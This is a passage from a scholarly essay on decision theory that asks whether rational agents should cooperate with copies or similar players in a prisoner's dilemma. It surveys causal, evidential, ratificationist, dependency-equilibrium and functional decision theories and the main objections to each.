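Neal does not always recommend taking both boxes. He thinks a predictor could be right nearly every time only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. He assumes that anything that functions like a mind is conscious, whatever it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious too. Someone facing the boxes could then not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

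Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, and wants the real person to have the money. If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs the real person $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. On average, one-boxing is better by $499,500, half the difference between those amounts. This is an ordinary causal calculation, and its result doesn't depend on how reliable the simulation is.

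Neal calculates that if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. That is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. He uses this result to argue against the idea that a person and her simulations are one chooser who must always act the same way.

Neal's argument for one-boxing requires the simulation to care about the real person. He grants that if it didn't, the chooser should decide as though she were real, and under causal decision theory she would take both boxes. But he finds such indifference bizarre in someone who thinks just like the real person and may be her. He also doubts that anyone can coherently care about herself but not about people who closely resemble her, because she changes from minute to minute and so would have no reason to care about her future self either.

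Causal decision theorists who each want only their own payoff defect even when they don't know which of them is the original and which is the copy. Suppose neither Rose nor her copy can tell. If Rose gives her cap, she loses 1 and the other gains 2, whichever one she is. So by the causal rule she keeps the cap.

If both of them wanted the original to do well, Rose would have a reason to give. The original would lose 1 if Rose was the original and gain 2 if she was the copy, for an average gain of 0.5. But players who want the same thing are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Neal avoids this difficulty in Newcomb's problem because the simulation has no winnings of its own to give up. The uncertainty about who is who is also easy to remove from the twin case. If one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red hat, each can see which she is, and they may still be almost certain to choose alike.

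If Neal is right that purely selfish concern is incoherent, then two copies who each want only their own payoff could not exist, and the hardest case for causal decision theory would disappear. However, a person can care about her future self because she will become that person, not because they are similar, and this reason doesn't apply to her copy, whom she will not become.

### Binding oneself before the copying

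Causal decision theorists can get copies to cooperate if they start early enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that before facing Newcomb's problem, they can think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though they consider taking one box irrational. The disposition causes the predictor to expect one-boxing.

Suppose Rose learns on Monday that someone will copy her on Tuesday, and that she and the copy will play on Friday. On Monday, she can still affect both players. If she makes herself into someone who gives her cap to her copies, both players will give on Friday and get 2 each. If she does nothing, both will keep and get 1 each. If she cares equally about both players, she should bind herself, and doing so would be worth sacrificing up to 1 per player. Merely resolving to give would not be enough, because on Friday each player will see that she can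 gain 1 by breaking the resolution.

The plan she should commit to depends on whom she cares about on Monday. If the two players will wear different hats and she cares only about the one in blue, her best plan is for the blue player to keep and the red player to give, so that the blue player gets 3.

Now suppose that Rose was copied on Sunday. On Monday, she and her copy are in separate rooms, each considering whether to bind herself to give on Friday. Rose can no longer affect the copy, so binding herself would lower her payoff by 1, and she decides against it. The copy reasons the same way. On Friday they both keep and get 1 each, although they are just as alike as the players in the first story.

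A causal decision theorist who could change how she makes decisions would therefore cooperate with copies made after the change and defect against copies made before it. She would still take both boxes if the predictor had made its prediction before she thought of making the change. No commitment she makes now can affect Oesterheld's distant agents, or a stranger who thinks like her because they were raised the same way.

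Causal decision theorists can defend treating the Sunday and Tuesday copies differently, since on Monday Rose can influence the Tuesday copy but not the Sunday one. They can also explain what goes wrong if she could have bound herself before the copying but didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the mistake of failing to prepare from the later choice, which may be rational given the circumstances the mistake created. But Rose and her Sunday copy had no chance to bind themselves. By the causal rule, neither made a mistake on Monday or Friday, yet each gets half of what she would have received if both had cooperated.

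## What follows if a player predicts her own choice as well as the other's?

The answer depends on what she holds fixed while she compares her options. If Rose supposes that she has already made her decision, and then asks whether to carry it out, she will usually keep her cap, because her forecast of Bill already reflects everything she can learn about him from her decision. If she instead revises that forecast each time she considers a different choice, she can have a reason to give her cap.

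### Choices that still look best once made

Examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the option with the highest conditional expected value, which his own formula recommends, is not always the one to choose (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). He therefore added a test to the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the person supposes that she has decided on it. The test uses only conditional probabilities and makes no reference to causes. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* discusses conservative revisions of evidential decision theory, which aim to reach the causal theorists' answers while staying evidential in spirit.

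The test treats deciding on an act and doing it as separate events. If someone supposes that she has decided on B, the value to her of actually doing A is

V(A, having decided on B) = P(S₁ | A, decided on B) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A, decided on B) × u(A, S₂) + …

B is ratifiable if, on this supposition, no other act has a higher value than B.

Suppose Bill is 90% likely to reach the same decision as Rose, and that once her decision is fixed, whether she carries it out tells her nothing more about him. The values are then:

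| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Supposing she has decided to give** | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| **Supposing she has decided to keep** | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Keeping is ratifiable but giving is not, because if Rose had decided to give, she would do better to keep. The result is the same for exact copies, where the top row becomes 2 and 3 and the bottom row 0 and 1. So Jeffrey's test leads to defection even against an exact copy.

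Hofstadter's defenders would object that if Rose changed her mind, Bill would probably change his too. But the test is how she would fare if her decision to give her cap stayed the same and she kept it anyway. That question makes sense only if she thinks there is some chance that she will decide one thing and do another.

### When the slips match too

Van Fraassen's objection to the test relies on the chance that a player fails to carry out her choice. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, which allows for such failures. If the twins are alike in these failures as well as in their decisions, Rose's act can be evidence about Bill's even after she has taken her own decision into account.

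Suppose Rose and Bill have both decided to give, and each has a 10% chance of slipping and keeping the cap instead. If their slips are unrelated, Bill is 90% likely to give whatever Rose does, and giving isn't ratifiable. But if Bill slips 80% of the time when Rose slips, he is about 98% likely to give if she gives and only 20% likely to give if she keeps. Giving is then worth about 1.96 to her and keeping is worth 1.4, so giving is ratifiable.

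Keeping also stops being ratifiable. If both have decided to keep but may slip and give by accident, Bill is 80% likely to give if Rose gives and about 2% likely if she keeps. Giving is then worth 1.6 to Rose and keeping about 1.04. With these slip rates, giving is the only ratifiable choice if Bill slips in more than 55% of the cases in which Rose does, and keeping is the only one if he slips in fewer.

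Causal decision theorists still recommend keeping, since Rose's slip has no effect on Bill's. Jeffrey's test therefore agrees with them only when a player's decision provides all the evidence about the other player. One could reply, as Ahmed does about smoking, that Rose chooses only what to try to do, so she cannot use a slip to get a better result. But this objection applies equally to Jeffrey's original argument for keeping, which also compares carrying out a decision with failing to carry it out.

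Jeffrey himself came to find the test problematic. In *Decision*, a later chapter, he asked how to tell whether someone who regards two events as correlated thinks that one promotes the other or that a third event promotes both. He looked for the answer in how her probabilities change.

### Revising the forecast while deliberating

Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as repeated revision of a player's forecast of her own choice. She starts with a probability for each of her options, calculates what each is worth, and shifts probability toward those that look better than her current mixture of options. She also updates her forecast of the other player, whom she expects to be deliberating too. She repeats these steps until the forecast of her own choice stops changing.

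One simple rule is to add to each option's probability the amount by which it beats the current mixture, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Rose starts with a 1/2 chance of giving. By the causal rule, keeping is worth 1 more than giving, so it beats the even mixture by 1/2. Adding this to the probability of keeping and rescaling leaves her with a 1/3 chance of giving. Repeating the step lowers that chance to 1/4, then 1/5, and so on toward zero, whatever she comes to expect of Bill.

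If Rose uses Jeffrey's conditional values instead and Bill is her exact copy, giving is worth 2 and keeping is worth 1. The same procedure then lowers the probability of *keeping* from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Whether she revises her forecast toward giving or keeping depends on whether she lets her estimate of Bill's choice differ between her two options, so predicting herself doesn't favor either one.

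In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus generalize Skyrms's model to players whose predictions of the other's choice can vary with their own choice. They find that such deliberation may never settle, which can also happen in the standard version. If it does settle, the players reach what Spohn calls a dependency equilibrium.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn thought of this equilibrium in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense because it seemed to require each player's choice to influence the other's. At the time, he firmly defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He returned to the idea in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* because he had come to think that a theory of rationality must be wrong if it rules out cooperation between rational players, even in a long series of games with a known end.

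A *dependency equilibrium* is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes under which each player can expect no better result, conditional on any other choice, than she can from the choices she has a positive probability of making. One family of these equilibria for the standard payoffs, where *p* is each player's probability of giving, looks like this:

| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
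| **Rose gives** | *p*(1 + *p*)/2 | *p*(1 − *p*)/2 |
| **Rose keeps** | *p*(1 − *p*)/2 | (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 |

Dividing each entry by its row total shows that Bill gives with probability (1 + *p*)/2 if Rose gives and *p*/2 if she keeps. The dependence gap is always 1/2, which is just large enough to make giving and keeping equally good for her, each worth 1 + *p*.

If *p* is 1/2, both players give with probability 3/8 and both keep with probability 3/8, so their choices match 75% of the time. Each gets 1.5 on average. If *p* is 0, both keep, and if *p* is 1, both give and get 2 each, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

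When both players are certain to give, the conditional probability that Bill gives if Rose keeps is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) solves this by starting with distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and letting them approach certainty. As *p* approaches 1, the probability that Bill gives if Rose keeps approaches 1/2. Rose can therefore be certain that both will give while thinking that, if she kept, Bill would be only 50% likely to give.

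Correlation alone would not support cooperation. In Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* (1974), a mediator can draw an outcome at random and tell each player only her own part in it. The players' choices may be correlated, but a player who considers disobeying the mediator holds her forecast of the other's choice fixed. Defection therefore still dominates, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In Spohn's version, her forecast changes with the option she is considering.

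Dependency equilibria need not be fair. In one of them, both players give with probability 1/3, only Rose gives with probability 1/3, and both keep with probability 1/3. Rose expects 1 whether she gives or keeps, and Bill expects 2 whether he gives or keeps. Dependency equilibria need not be cooperative either, since every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. The concept therefore permits cooperation without requiring it, but Spohn and colleagues point out that cooperation becomes the only rational choice if the players also follow a rule of picking an equilibrium that cannot be improved for both.

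### A shared cause in the players' minds

Spohn answers his own worry about mutual influence by arguing that a common cause can link the players' choices, as schooling linked Ann's and Ben's answers. The prisoners may have committed many crimes together, with plenty of time to shape each other's beliefs before the police separated them. Spohn and colleagues therefore reject the charge of magical thinking, which assumes that a player who expects the choices to match must believe she is causing the match.

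Some causal theorists would object that this is a mistaken view of choice. They treat a choice as an intervention from outside the model, so in their view Rose's choice cannot share a cause with Bill's. Spohn replies that decision theory explains people's acts by their beliefs and desires, which also have causes.

Spohn represents this with *reflexive decision theory*. An ordinary decision model contains a person's options and the probabilities and values she assigns, but not her state of mind in assigning them. A reflexive model includes that state, which he calls her decision situation, and treats it as a cause of her act that may also have other effects.

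The toxin puzzle, which Spohn discusses, shows why this might matter. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars at midnight if, at that moment, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, drinking can no longer affect the payment, so you seem to have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, you can't form the intention. In a reflexive model, the state of mind that leads you to drink also leads to the payment, so it can be better overall than one that leads to neither. Spohn uses similar reasoning in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* to argue that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, he thinks the players can either keep the link between their decision situations and cooperate, or break it and defect.

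The argument is more convincing for the toxin puzzle than for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The billionaire's payment depends on your intention, whereas Rose's state of mind when she chooses has no effect on Bill in his cell. Rose and Bill's history explains why they are alike, but Lewis could accept that explanation and still defect.

Eells's tickle defense is also a problem for Spohn, since Rose may already know the beliefs and desires that link her to Bill. Spohn and colleagues say that an outside observer can be the one who is uncertain about the players' states of mind, while Rose is aware of her own. But then, when she chooses, Rose may not have the probabilities that make giving as good as keeping.

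### How likely the other is to switch with you

Other equilibrium concepts build the likeness into the comparison each player makes. In the economist John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, a player asks whether she would gain if everyone made the same change she is considering. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads to mutual cooperation. Roemer presents the rule as a quasi-moral norm of doing the right thing if others do it too. It applies only to games where the players are in roughly the same position. Spohn and colleagues show that Kantian equilibria are a special case of dependency equilibria, which do not need a moral motive.

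Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, allow for partial likeness. They wanted to describe how language models reason when someone tells them how similar they are to the other player. In their *similarity equilibrium*, both players start with the same strategy *s*, and each considers switching to another strategy *s*′. She assumes that the other will switch with her with probability *b* and otherwise stay with *s*. The starting strategy is an equilibrium if, for every *s*′,

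u(*s*, *s*) ≥ u(*s*′, *b* *s*′ + (1 − *b*) *s*)

Here u is her expected payoff, with her own strategy listed first. With the standard payoffs:

- If both are keeping and Rose considers giving, she expects 2*b* + 0(1 − *b*), or 2*b*, instead of 1.
- If both are giving and she considers keeping, she expects 1*b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, instead of 2.

If *b* is above 1/2, giving is better in both cases, so mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium. If *b* is below 1/2, keeping is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only one. At exactly 1/2, any shared strategy is an equilibrium, including a random one.

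This threshold is consistent with the earlier finding that Bill must be more than 75% likely to match Rose, because *b* is the chance that he switches if she does, while the 75% is the chance that they match. Suppose both are keeping and *b* is 1/2. Bill is certain to match Rose if she keeps and 50% likely to match her if she gives, an average of 75%. So *b* is the dependence gap. Kundu and colleagues find that the threshold falls to 1/5 or 1/10 when the other player's cooperation is worth 5 or 10 instead of 2 and cooperating still means giving up 1.

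In some prisoner's dilemmas, no single value of *b* separates mutual defection from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter, the definition leads to mutual defection when *b* is at most 1/4 and mutual cooperation when *b* is at least 2/3. Between these values, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is 2/3 when *b* is 1/2.

The concept reduces to symmetric Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, because each player then considers switching alone. When *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and must use the best shared strategy. For two players who are nearly copies, with *b* at 0.9, any equilibrium payoff falls short of the best shared payoff by at most a tenth of the range between the game's highest and lowest payoffs.

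But some games have no similarity equilibrium. Suppose two sellers can each set a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If they set the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. With *b* at 0.45, if both charge 5, each expects 5.1 from switching to 4. Each also gains by undercutting when both charge 4 or 3. If both charge 2, each expects 2.25 from switching to 5, because the other may switch with her. No shared price is stable, and randomizing doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

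### Where the dependence comes from

Kundu and colleagues say that their concept requires some evidential reasoning and that a causal decision theorist would not cooperate at any value of *b*. Dependency equilibria assume something similar, since a player compares her options by their conditional values. A critic can therefore object that both concepts assume what an argument for cooperating needs to establish, namely that the players' choices are dependent and that a player is entitled to rely on that dependence.

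The objection is especially serious for dependency equilibria, because their definition allows very strange beliefs. Spohn and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. Both options are then worth 0 to her, so neither is better. This counts as a dependency equilibrium, even though the players have a common interest and both get nothing.

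Spohn criticizes Davis's symmetry argument for not ruling out mutual defection, but his own equilibria don't rule it out either. He adds an exact account of which beliefs and choices are consistent with each other for players who maximize conditional expected value.

He defends his assumption by arguing that standard game theory makes an equally large one when it treats the players' choices as statistically independent, since complete independence is as extreme as complete dependence. This is a good reason not to treat independence as the default, but it doesn't give Rose grounds to think that the gap between her and Bill is more than 1/2, or persuade a causal theorist that the gap matters.

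*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how players could learn the dependence between their choices. Most theories of learning agents separate the agent from its environment, so the agent predicts what it will observe but not what it will do. The paper's *embedded Bayesian agents* instead have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions and observations together. If the evidence suggests that similar agents behave alike, such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about theirs, and so cooperate with its copy.

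Their main result assumes that each agent gives some initial probability, however small, to the universe it is really in, a condition called a *grain of truth*. Each agent's predictions then converge on the true probabilities, even though the other agents are also learning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' behavior comes as close as one likes to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'.

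A separate concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, describes what is best given the agents' actual similarities, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that they will reach it. An agent that has settled on always defecting gets no further evidence of what its copy does when the agent itself cooperates, so it could keep underestimating how alike they are.

The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee, because the agent's hypotheses must cover universes containing other agents as complex as itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that certain idealized agents can meet this condition while considering every computable universe. Their construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

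These idealized agents initially assign more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents can have a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description covers both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent always expects its own behavior to carry some information about its environment, which may include other agents. The agent therefore has a reason to expect dependence before it has met anyone. But the amount of information could be very small, and with the standard payoffs a player needs a gap of more than 1/2.

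### Can a player assign probabilities to her own choice?

Spohn himself has argued that a deliberating player assigns no probabilities to the actions she is choosing between. In *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier paper in which he still accepted defection in a single game, he wrote that she works out which action is best and may then form a belief that she will do it, but that this belief plays no part in her reasoning. If he is right, a player cannot use a forecast of her own choice as Skyrms's model requires.

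One argument for this view concerns betting. The price someone would pay for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains is a rough guide to how likely she thinks rain is. But if the ticket pays 10 when Rose gives her cap, Rose can buy it and then give the cap. The price she would pay reflects what she is willing to do, rather than how likely she thought she was, before the offer, to give the cap.

Spohn avoids the problem by assigning probabilities to decision situations instead. On Monday, Rose can estimate how likely she is to have certain beliefs and desires on Friday, and work out what she would choose given them. From these probabilities she can forecast Friday's choice before she is deciding what to do. This works for planning ahead, but Spohn's restriction applies again on Friday, when she has to decide.

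Jeffrey later argued that people who face Newcomb problems are not making decisions at all, because they have so much evidence connecting their acts to the state of the world that they cannot see their choices as free causes of what happens. One answer is that a deliberating person can create new evidence about what she will do. Rose's firm decision to give her cap is better evidence of what she will do than the record, however strongly the record suggests she will keep it.

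Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, also suspects that something goes wrong when a person's reasoning about a choice refers to itself. He compares it to the paradoxes about truth, such as "This sentence is false", and proposes a principle that blocks this kind of circular reasoning. Rose's reasoning would be circular if she had to know what she would choose in order to work out what to choose. Skyrms's model is less prone to this problem because the player starts with a provisional forecast and keeps revising it.

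The evidential case for cooperating with a copy uses the probability that Bill will give, conditional on each of Rose's options, but not the probability that Rose will give. Textbooks define a conditional probability by dividing by the probability of the condition, which here is Rose's choice, but one can also take conditional probabilities as basic, as Spohn prefers. So someone who thinks a deliberating player can't predict her own choice can still be an evidential decision theorist and cooperate with a copy.

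## Can a player choose for every copy of her reasoning at once?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a player should choose as though she were choosing for every copy of her reasoning. Rose treats her decision as the output of a procedure and supposes that the procedure gives the same output in her cell as everywhere else it runs. If Bill is her exact copy, she only has to compare the outcome where both give with the outcome where both keep.

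### From Drescher to functional decision theory

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, gave an early account of this kind in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He wanted to explain how choice and ethics fit into a universe where everything follows fixed laws. In such a universe, he argued, an act can be a means to an end it does not cause, as long as the end would come about if one acted that way. On this view, cooperating with someone who reasons as you do is a means to their cooperation. Drescher used the prisoner's dilemma to argue from self-interest to something like the golden rule.

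In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tried to formalize Hofstadter's superrationality. The theory's basic rule, as summarized in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), is to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out. Yudkowsky also answers Nozick's question to one-boxers about how Newcomb's problem differs from the cases of inherited disease. Before the prediction, even a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box, but in the disease cases she would have no reason to bind herself to give up chewing gum, because that would not change her genes.

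Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being a program S that has received an input X and must return an output. If S returns "give", every program that runs S on X gets "give". So does every program that runs S′ on X, where S′ is a different program that always returns the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S. When Rose plays against a copy of herself who has the same information, the universe runs S on X twice, so the output of S determines both players' moves.

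The theory is "updateless" because S does not discard the possibilities that its input seems to rule out. Suppose someone tosses a coin and will give S $10,000 on tails if he predicts that S would have paid him $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $100. S pays, because a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. Dai recalls in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he started with anthropic reasoning, which is about what people can infer from their own existence and place in the world, rather than with the prisoner's dilemma. The same idea then seemed to help with cooperation.

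*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) picked out two ideas from this work: choosing whole policies, and asking what would follow if a computation had a different output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) built the best-known version around the second idea, and its first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The decision theorist Abram Demski notes that Yudkowsky shares Hofstadter's basic intuition. Hofstadter coined a new word for it, while Yudkowsky tried to reclaim the word "rational".

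### The twin case step by step

Suppose again that Bill is Rose's exact copy and has the same information. To use FDT, Rose draws a graph of what depends on what. At the top is *F*, the output of the procedure that both players are running. One arrow goes from *F* to Rose's act and another from *F* to Bill's act. Arrows from both acts lead to Rose's payoff. She then works through the graph twice:

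1. She sets *F* to "give" and follows the arrows. She gives, Bill gives, and she gets 2.
2. She sets *F* to "keep" and follows the arrows. She keeps, Bill keeps, and she gets 1.

Since 2 is more than 1, the procedure outputs "give".

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three decision theories as three ways of calculating an expected payoff V for an option *a*:

- Evidential: E(V | act = *a*)
- Causal: E(V | do(act = *a*))
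- Functional: E(V | do(*F* = *a*))

The *do* operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value and updates only what lies downstream of it. An evidential decision theorist instead supposes that she has observed her own act, then reasons back up to *F* and down to Bill's act. A causal decision theorist sets her own act and cuts the arrow leading into it, so *F* and Bill's act stay as they were.

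| | What Rose supposes | Probability that Bill gives | Giving | Keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | She learns what she did | 1 if she gave, 0 if she kept | 2 | 1 |
| **Causal** | Only her act changes | *c* either way | 2*c* | 1 + 2*c* |
| **Functional** | The shared output changes | 1 if it is "give", 0 if it is "keep" | 2 | 1 |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculation isn't circular, even though the procedure refers to its own output to produce it, because Rose only needs a name for the output and doesn't need to know its value. Programmers have long known how to write a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

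Rose can work out that she will give her cap, so she is sure that Bill will give his too. Even so, like a superrational player, she has no reason to switch at the last moment. To imagine keeping her cap, she has to imagine the procedure having a different output, and then Bill keeps his as well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048.

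They also deny that dominance can settle the matter. Keeping dominates if one holds Bill's act fixed while changing Rose's, but giving is better if one holds fixed the fact that both acts come from the same procedure. Each decision theory has its own version of dominance, so a causal or functional decision theorist who appeals to hers is restating her theory, not offering a separate argument for it.

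### A correlation that does not count

Evidential and functional decision theorists agree about exact copies but disagree about a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised. Rose hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumor is true writes a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Rose receives the letter, which explains this rule.

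Under evidential decision theory, she should pay. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

Under FDT she should refuse. Her procedure's response to such a letter affects whether the predictor sends it, but not whether there are termites. If the chance of termites was 10% before any letter came, a procedure that pays loses $100,900 on average and one that refuses loses $100,000, because paying brings more letters without making termites less likely.

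A causal decision theorist also refuses to pay. The tickle defense does not help the evidential decision theorist, because paying is still good news about the termites even if she knows all her desires. So FDT differs from evidential decision theory. A functional decision theorist cooperates with her copy because the copy's act depends on the output she is working out, and she ignores the termites because their presence doesn't depend on that output.

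### Imagining an output the procedure does not give

If the procedure outputs "give" on this input, it is logically necessary that it does. To evaluate keeping, Rose must imagine the same procedure outputting "keep" on the same input, which is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to something other than 7336. To reason about what would follow from such an impossibility, she needs what decision theorists call a *logical counterfactual*. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no satisfactory account of this reasoning, and they call that lack the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

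The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), published objections he had raised as a referee for a philosophy journal. Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove a claim by contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. If Rose reasoned that way, she could conclude both that Bill would keep if the procedure output "keep" and that he would give. To block the unwanted conclusions, she would have to be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while doubting something they imply. Her degrees of belief would then break the ordinary rules of probability.

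Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Rose is in a similar position while she is still thinking, since she does not yet know which output is impossible. But the comparison doesn't show what else she should change when she changes the output.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the player already has a graph that correctly shows what depends on her reasoning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formally defines FDT and shows how much this assumption matters in the twin dilemma. In a model of physical causes, Bill's way of deciding does not depend on Rose's, so she has no reason to cooperate even if she chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. An arrow from Rose's way of deciding to Bill's appears only if the model also includes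 logical consequences, which would take something like a formal theory of logical causation. No such theory exists yet, so whoever draws the graph has to add that arrow by judgment. This is easy for exact copies but harder for most partners, whose reasoning only partly matches the player's.

Schwarz asks why Rose can't suppose something possible instead, such as that she is the kind of person who gives. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which a player asks what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. They rejected it because Rose would have to imagine her copy using the different procedure too, so that their choices still matched, and she would still need an account of what else changes when her procedure does.

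Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of imagining something just as impossible, namely a player's body doing one thing while her procedure outputs another. Schwarz replies that when causal decision theorists consider what would happen if Rose gave, they imagine that her own decision procedure outputs "give". In the twin case, that means imagining that Rose and Bill run different procedures, which is possible but sets aside the fact that he is her exact copy.

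One way to avoid the problem is to go back to conditional probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues say that their embedded agents achieve the cooperation with copies that FDT was designed for, but use ordinary Bayesian conditioning instead of logical counterfactuals, which they describe as not yet mathematically well defined. They class their framework as a form of evidential decision theory, so it lacks FDT's reason for refusing to pay in the termite case.

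### When do two procedures count as one?

The players don't have to be alike in every way. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, points out that your replica could have another hair color or like different food, as long as you both decide about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for two calculators of different designs, and for a predictor who has only an accurate mental picture of the player. Dai's S′ can be a very different program from S if it gives the same outputs on the relevant inputs.

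However, two procedures don't count as one just because they agree on the current input. Suppose Bill always gives away his cap without thinking. If Rose's procedure also outputs "give", the two agree on this input, but Bill would still have given if her procedure had output "keep". She should therefore keep her cap and get 3. To count as one, two procedures have to agree for a reason that would still hold if the output were different. Which procedures count as one therefore depends on the missing theory of logical counterfactuals.

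In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical object is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators do different sums if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same sums in different notation if it means "positive" there. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is right. If the same is true of people, nothing determines whether Rose and Bill share a procedure, or what FDT recommends to them.

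This objection is weakest for exact copies in identical rooms, whose procedures are the same unless one interprets the two identical machines differently. It is much stronger for a stranger or a machine of a different design, because the choice of interpretation can then decide whether the two players' procedures count as the same. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many procedures at once. Part of the American economy might happen to mirror Rose's reasoning, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her decision.

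He also objects that small differences would matter too much. In a long row of partners that runs from Rose's copy to a complete stranger, each only slightly different from the one before, FDT must switch from cooperating to defecting at some point. A defender can say that evidential decision theory also has a switching point, when the chance of a match falls to 75%, and that nobody finds that absurd. This is a good reply if sharing a procedure comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the dependence between a player and a predictor is weaker, but still present, when the predictor is imperfect. They offer no way to measure it.

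The copies may also differ in what they see. Suppose Rose wears a blue hat and her copy a red one. Strictly, they are running the same procedure on different inputs. Schwarz asks whether a player who supposes a different output for one input may hold the procedure's outputs for other inputs fixed. If Rose may hold the output for her copy fixed, she should keep her cap. If she may not, because the hats play no part in the reasoning, she should give. Most people would say that the color of a hat can't matter here, but the theory as Yudkowsky and Soares state it doesn't explain why.

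### Partners who are merely correlated

Two calculators that give the same sum are alike in a way that FDT counts. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the first kind of link *subjunctive dependence* and treat the second as mere statistics. Suppose Rose thinks that Bill is 80% likely to match her, whichever choice she makes. Her decision under FDT depends on the reason:

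- There is a 60% chance that Bill is running her procedure, and otherwise he is equally likely to give or keep. If the procedure outputs "give", Bill gives with probability 0.8. If it outputs "keep", he gives with probability 0.2. Giving is worth 1.6 and keeping 1.4, so Rose should give.
- Bill decides in some other way, and their choices tend to match only because of how their parents raised them. Changing the output of Rose's procedure changes nothing about Bill. If she thinks he is 50% likely to give, giving is worth 1 and keeping 2, so she should keep.

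In both cases, an evidential decision theorist gives, because the conditional probabilities are the same. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats two players with similar decision procedures as in the first case. When the players' decisions are 80% correlated and Rose's procedure outputs "cooperate", the other player cooperates with probability 0.8.

MacAskill thinks that most realistic correlations are of the second kind. A predictor could do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Neal's predictor, which sorts people by traits such as brain size, doesn't run anyone's reasoning either. FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes against either predictor. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for taking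 one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its predictions.

That is a serious problem for anyone who came to FDT from Newcomb's problem, but less of one for someone who came from Hofstadter. Superrational players were always supposed to match because they follow the same argument, not because they share an upbringing. But it means FDT supports cooperation between ordinary people less often than evidential decision theory does, because similar habits are common and it is hard to show that two strangers follow the same reasoning.

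### Does cooperating with a copy show that the theory is better?

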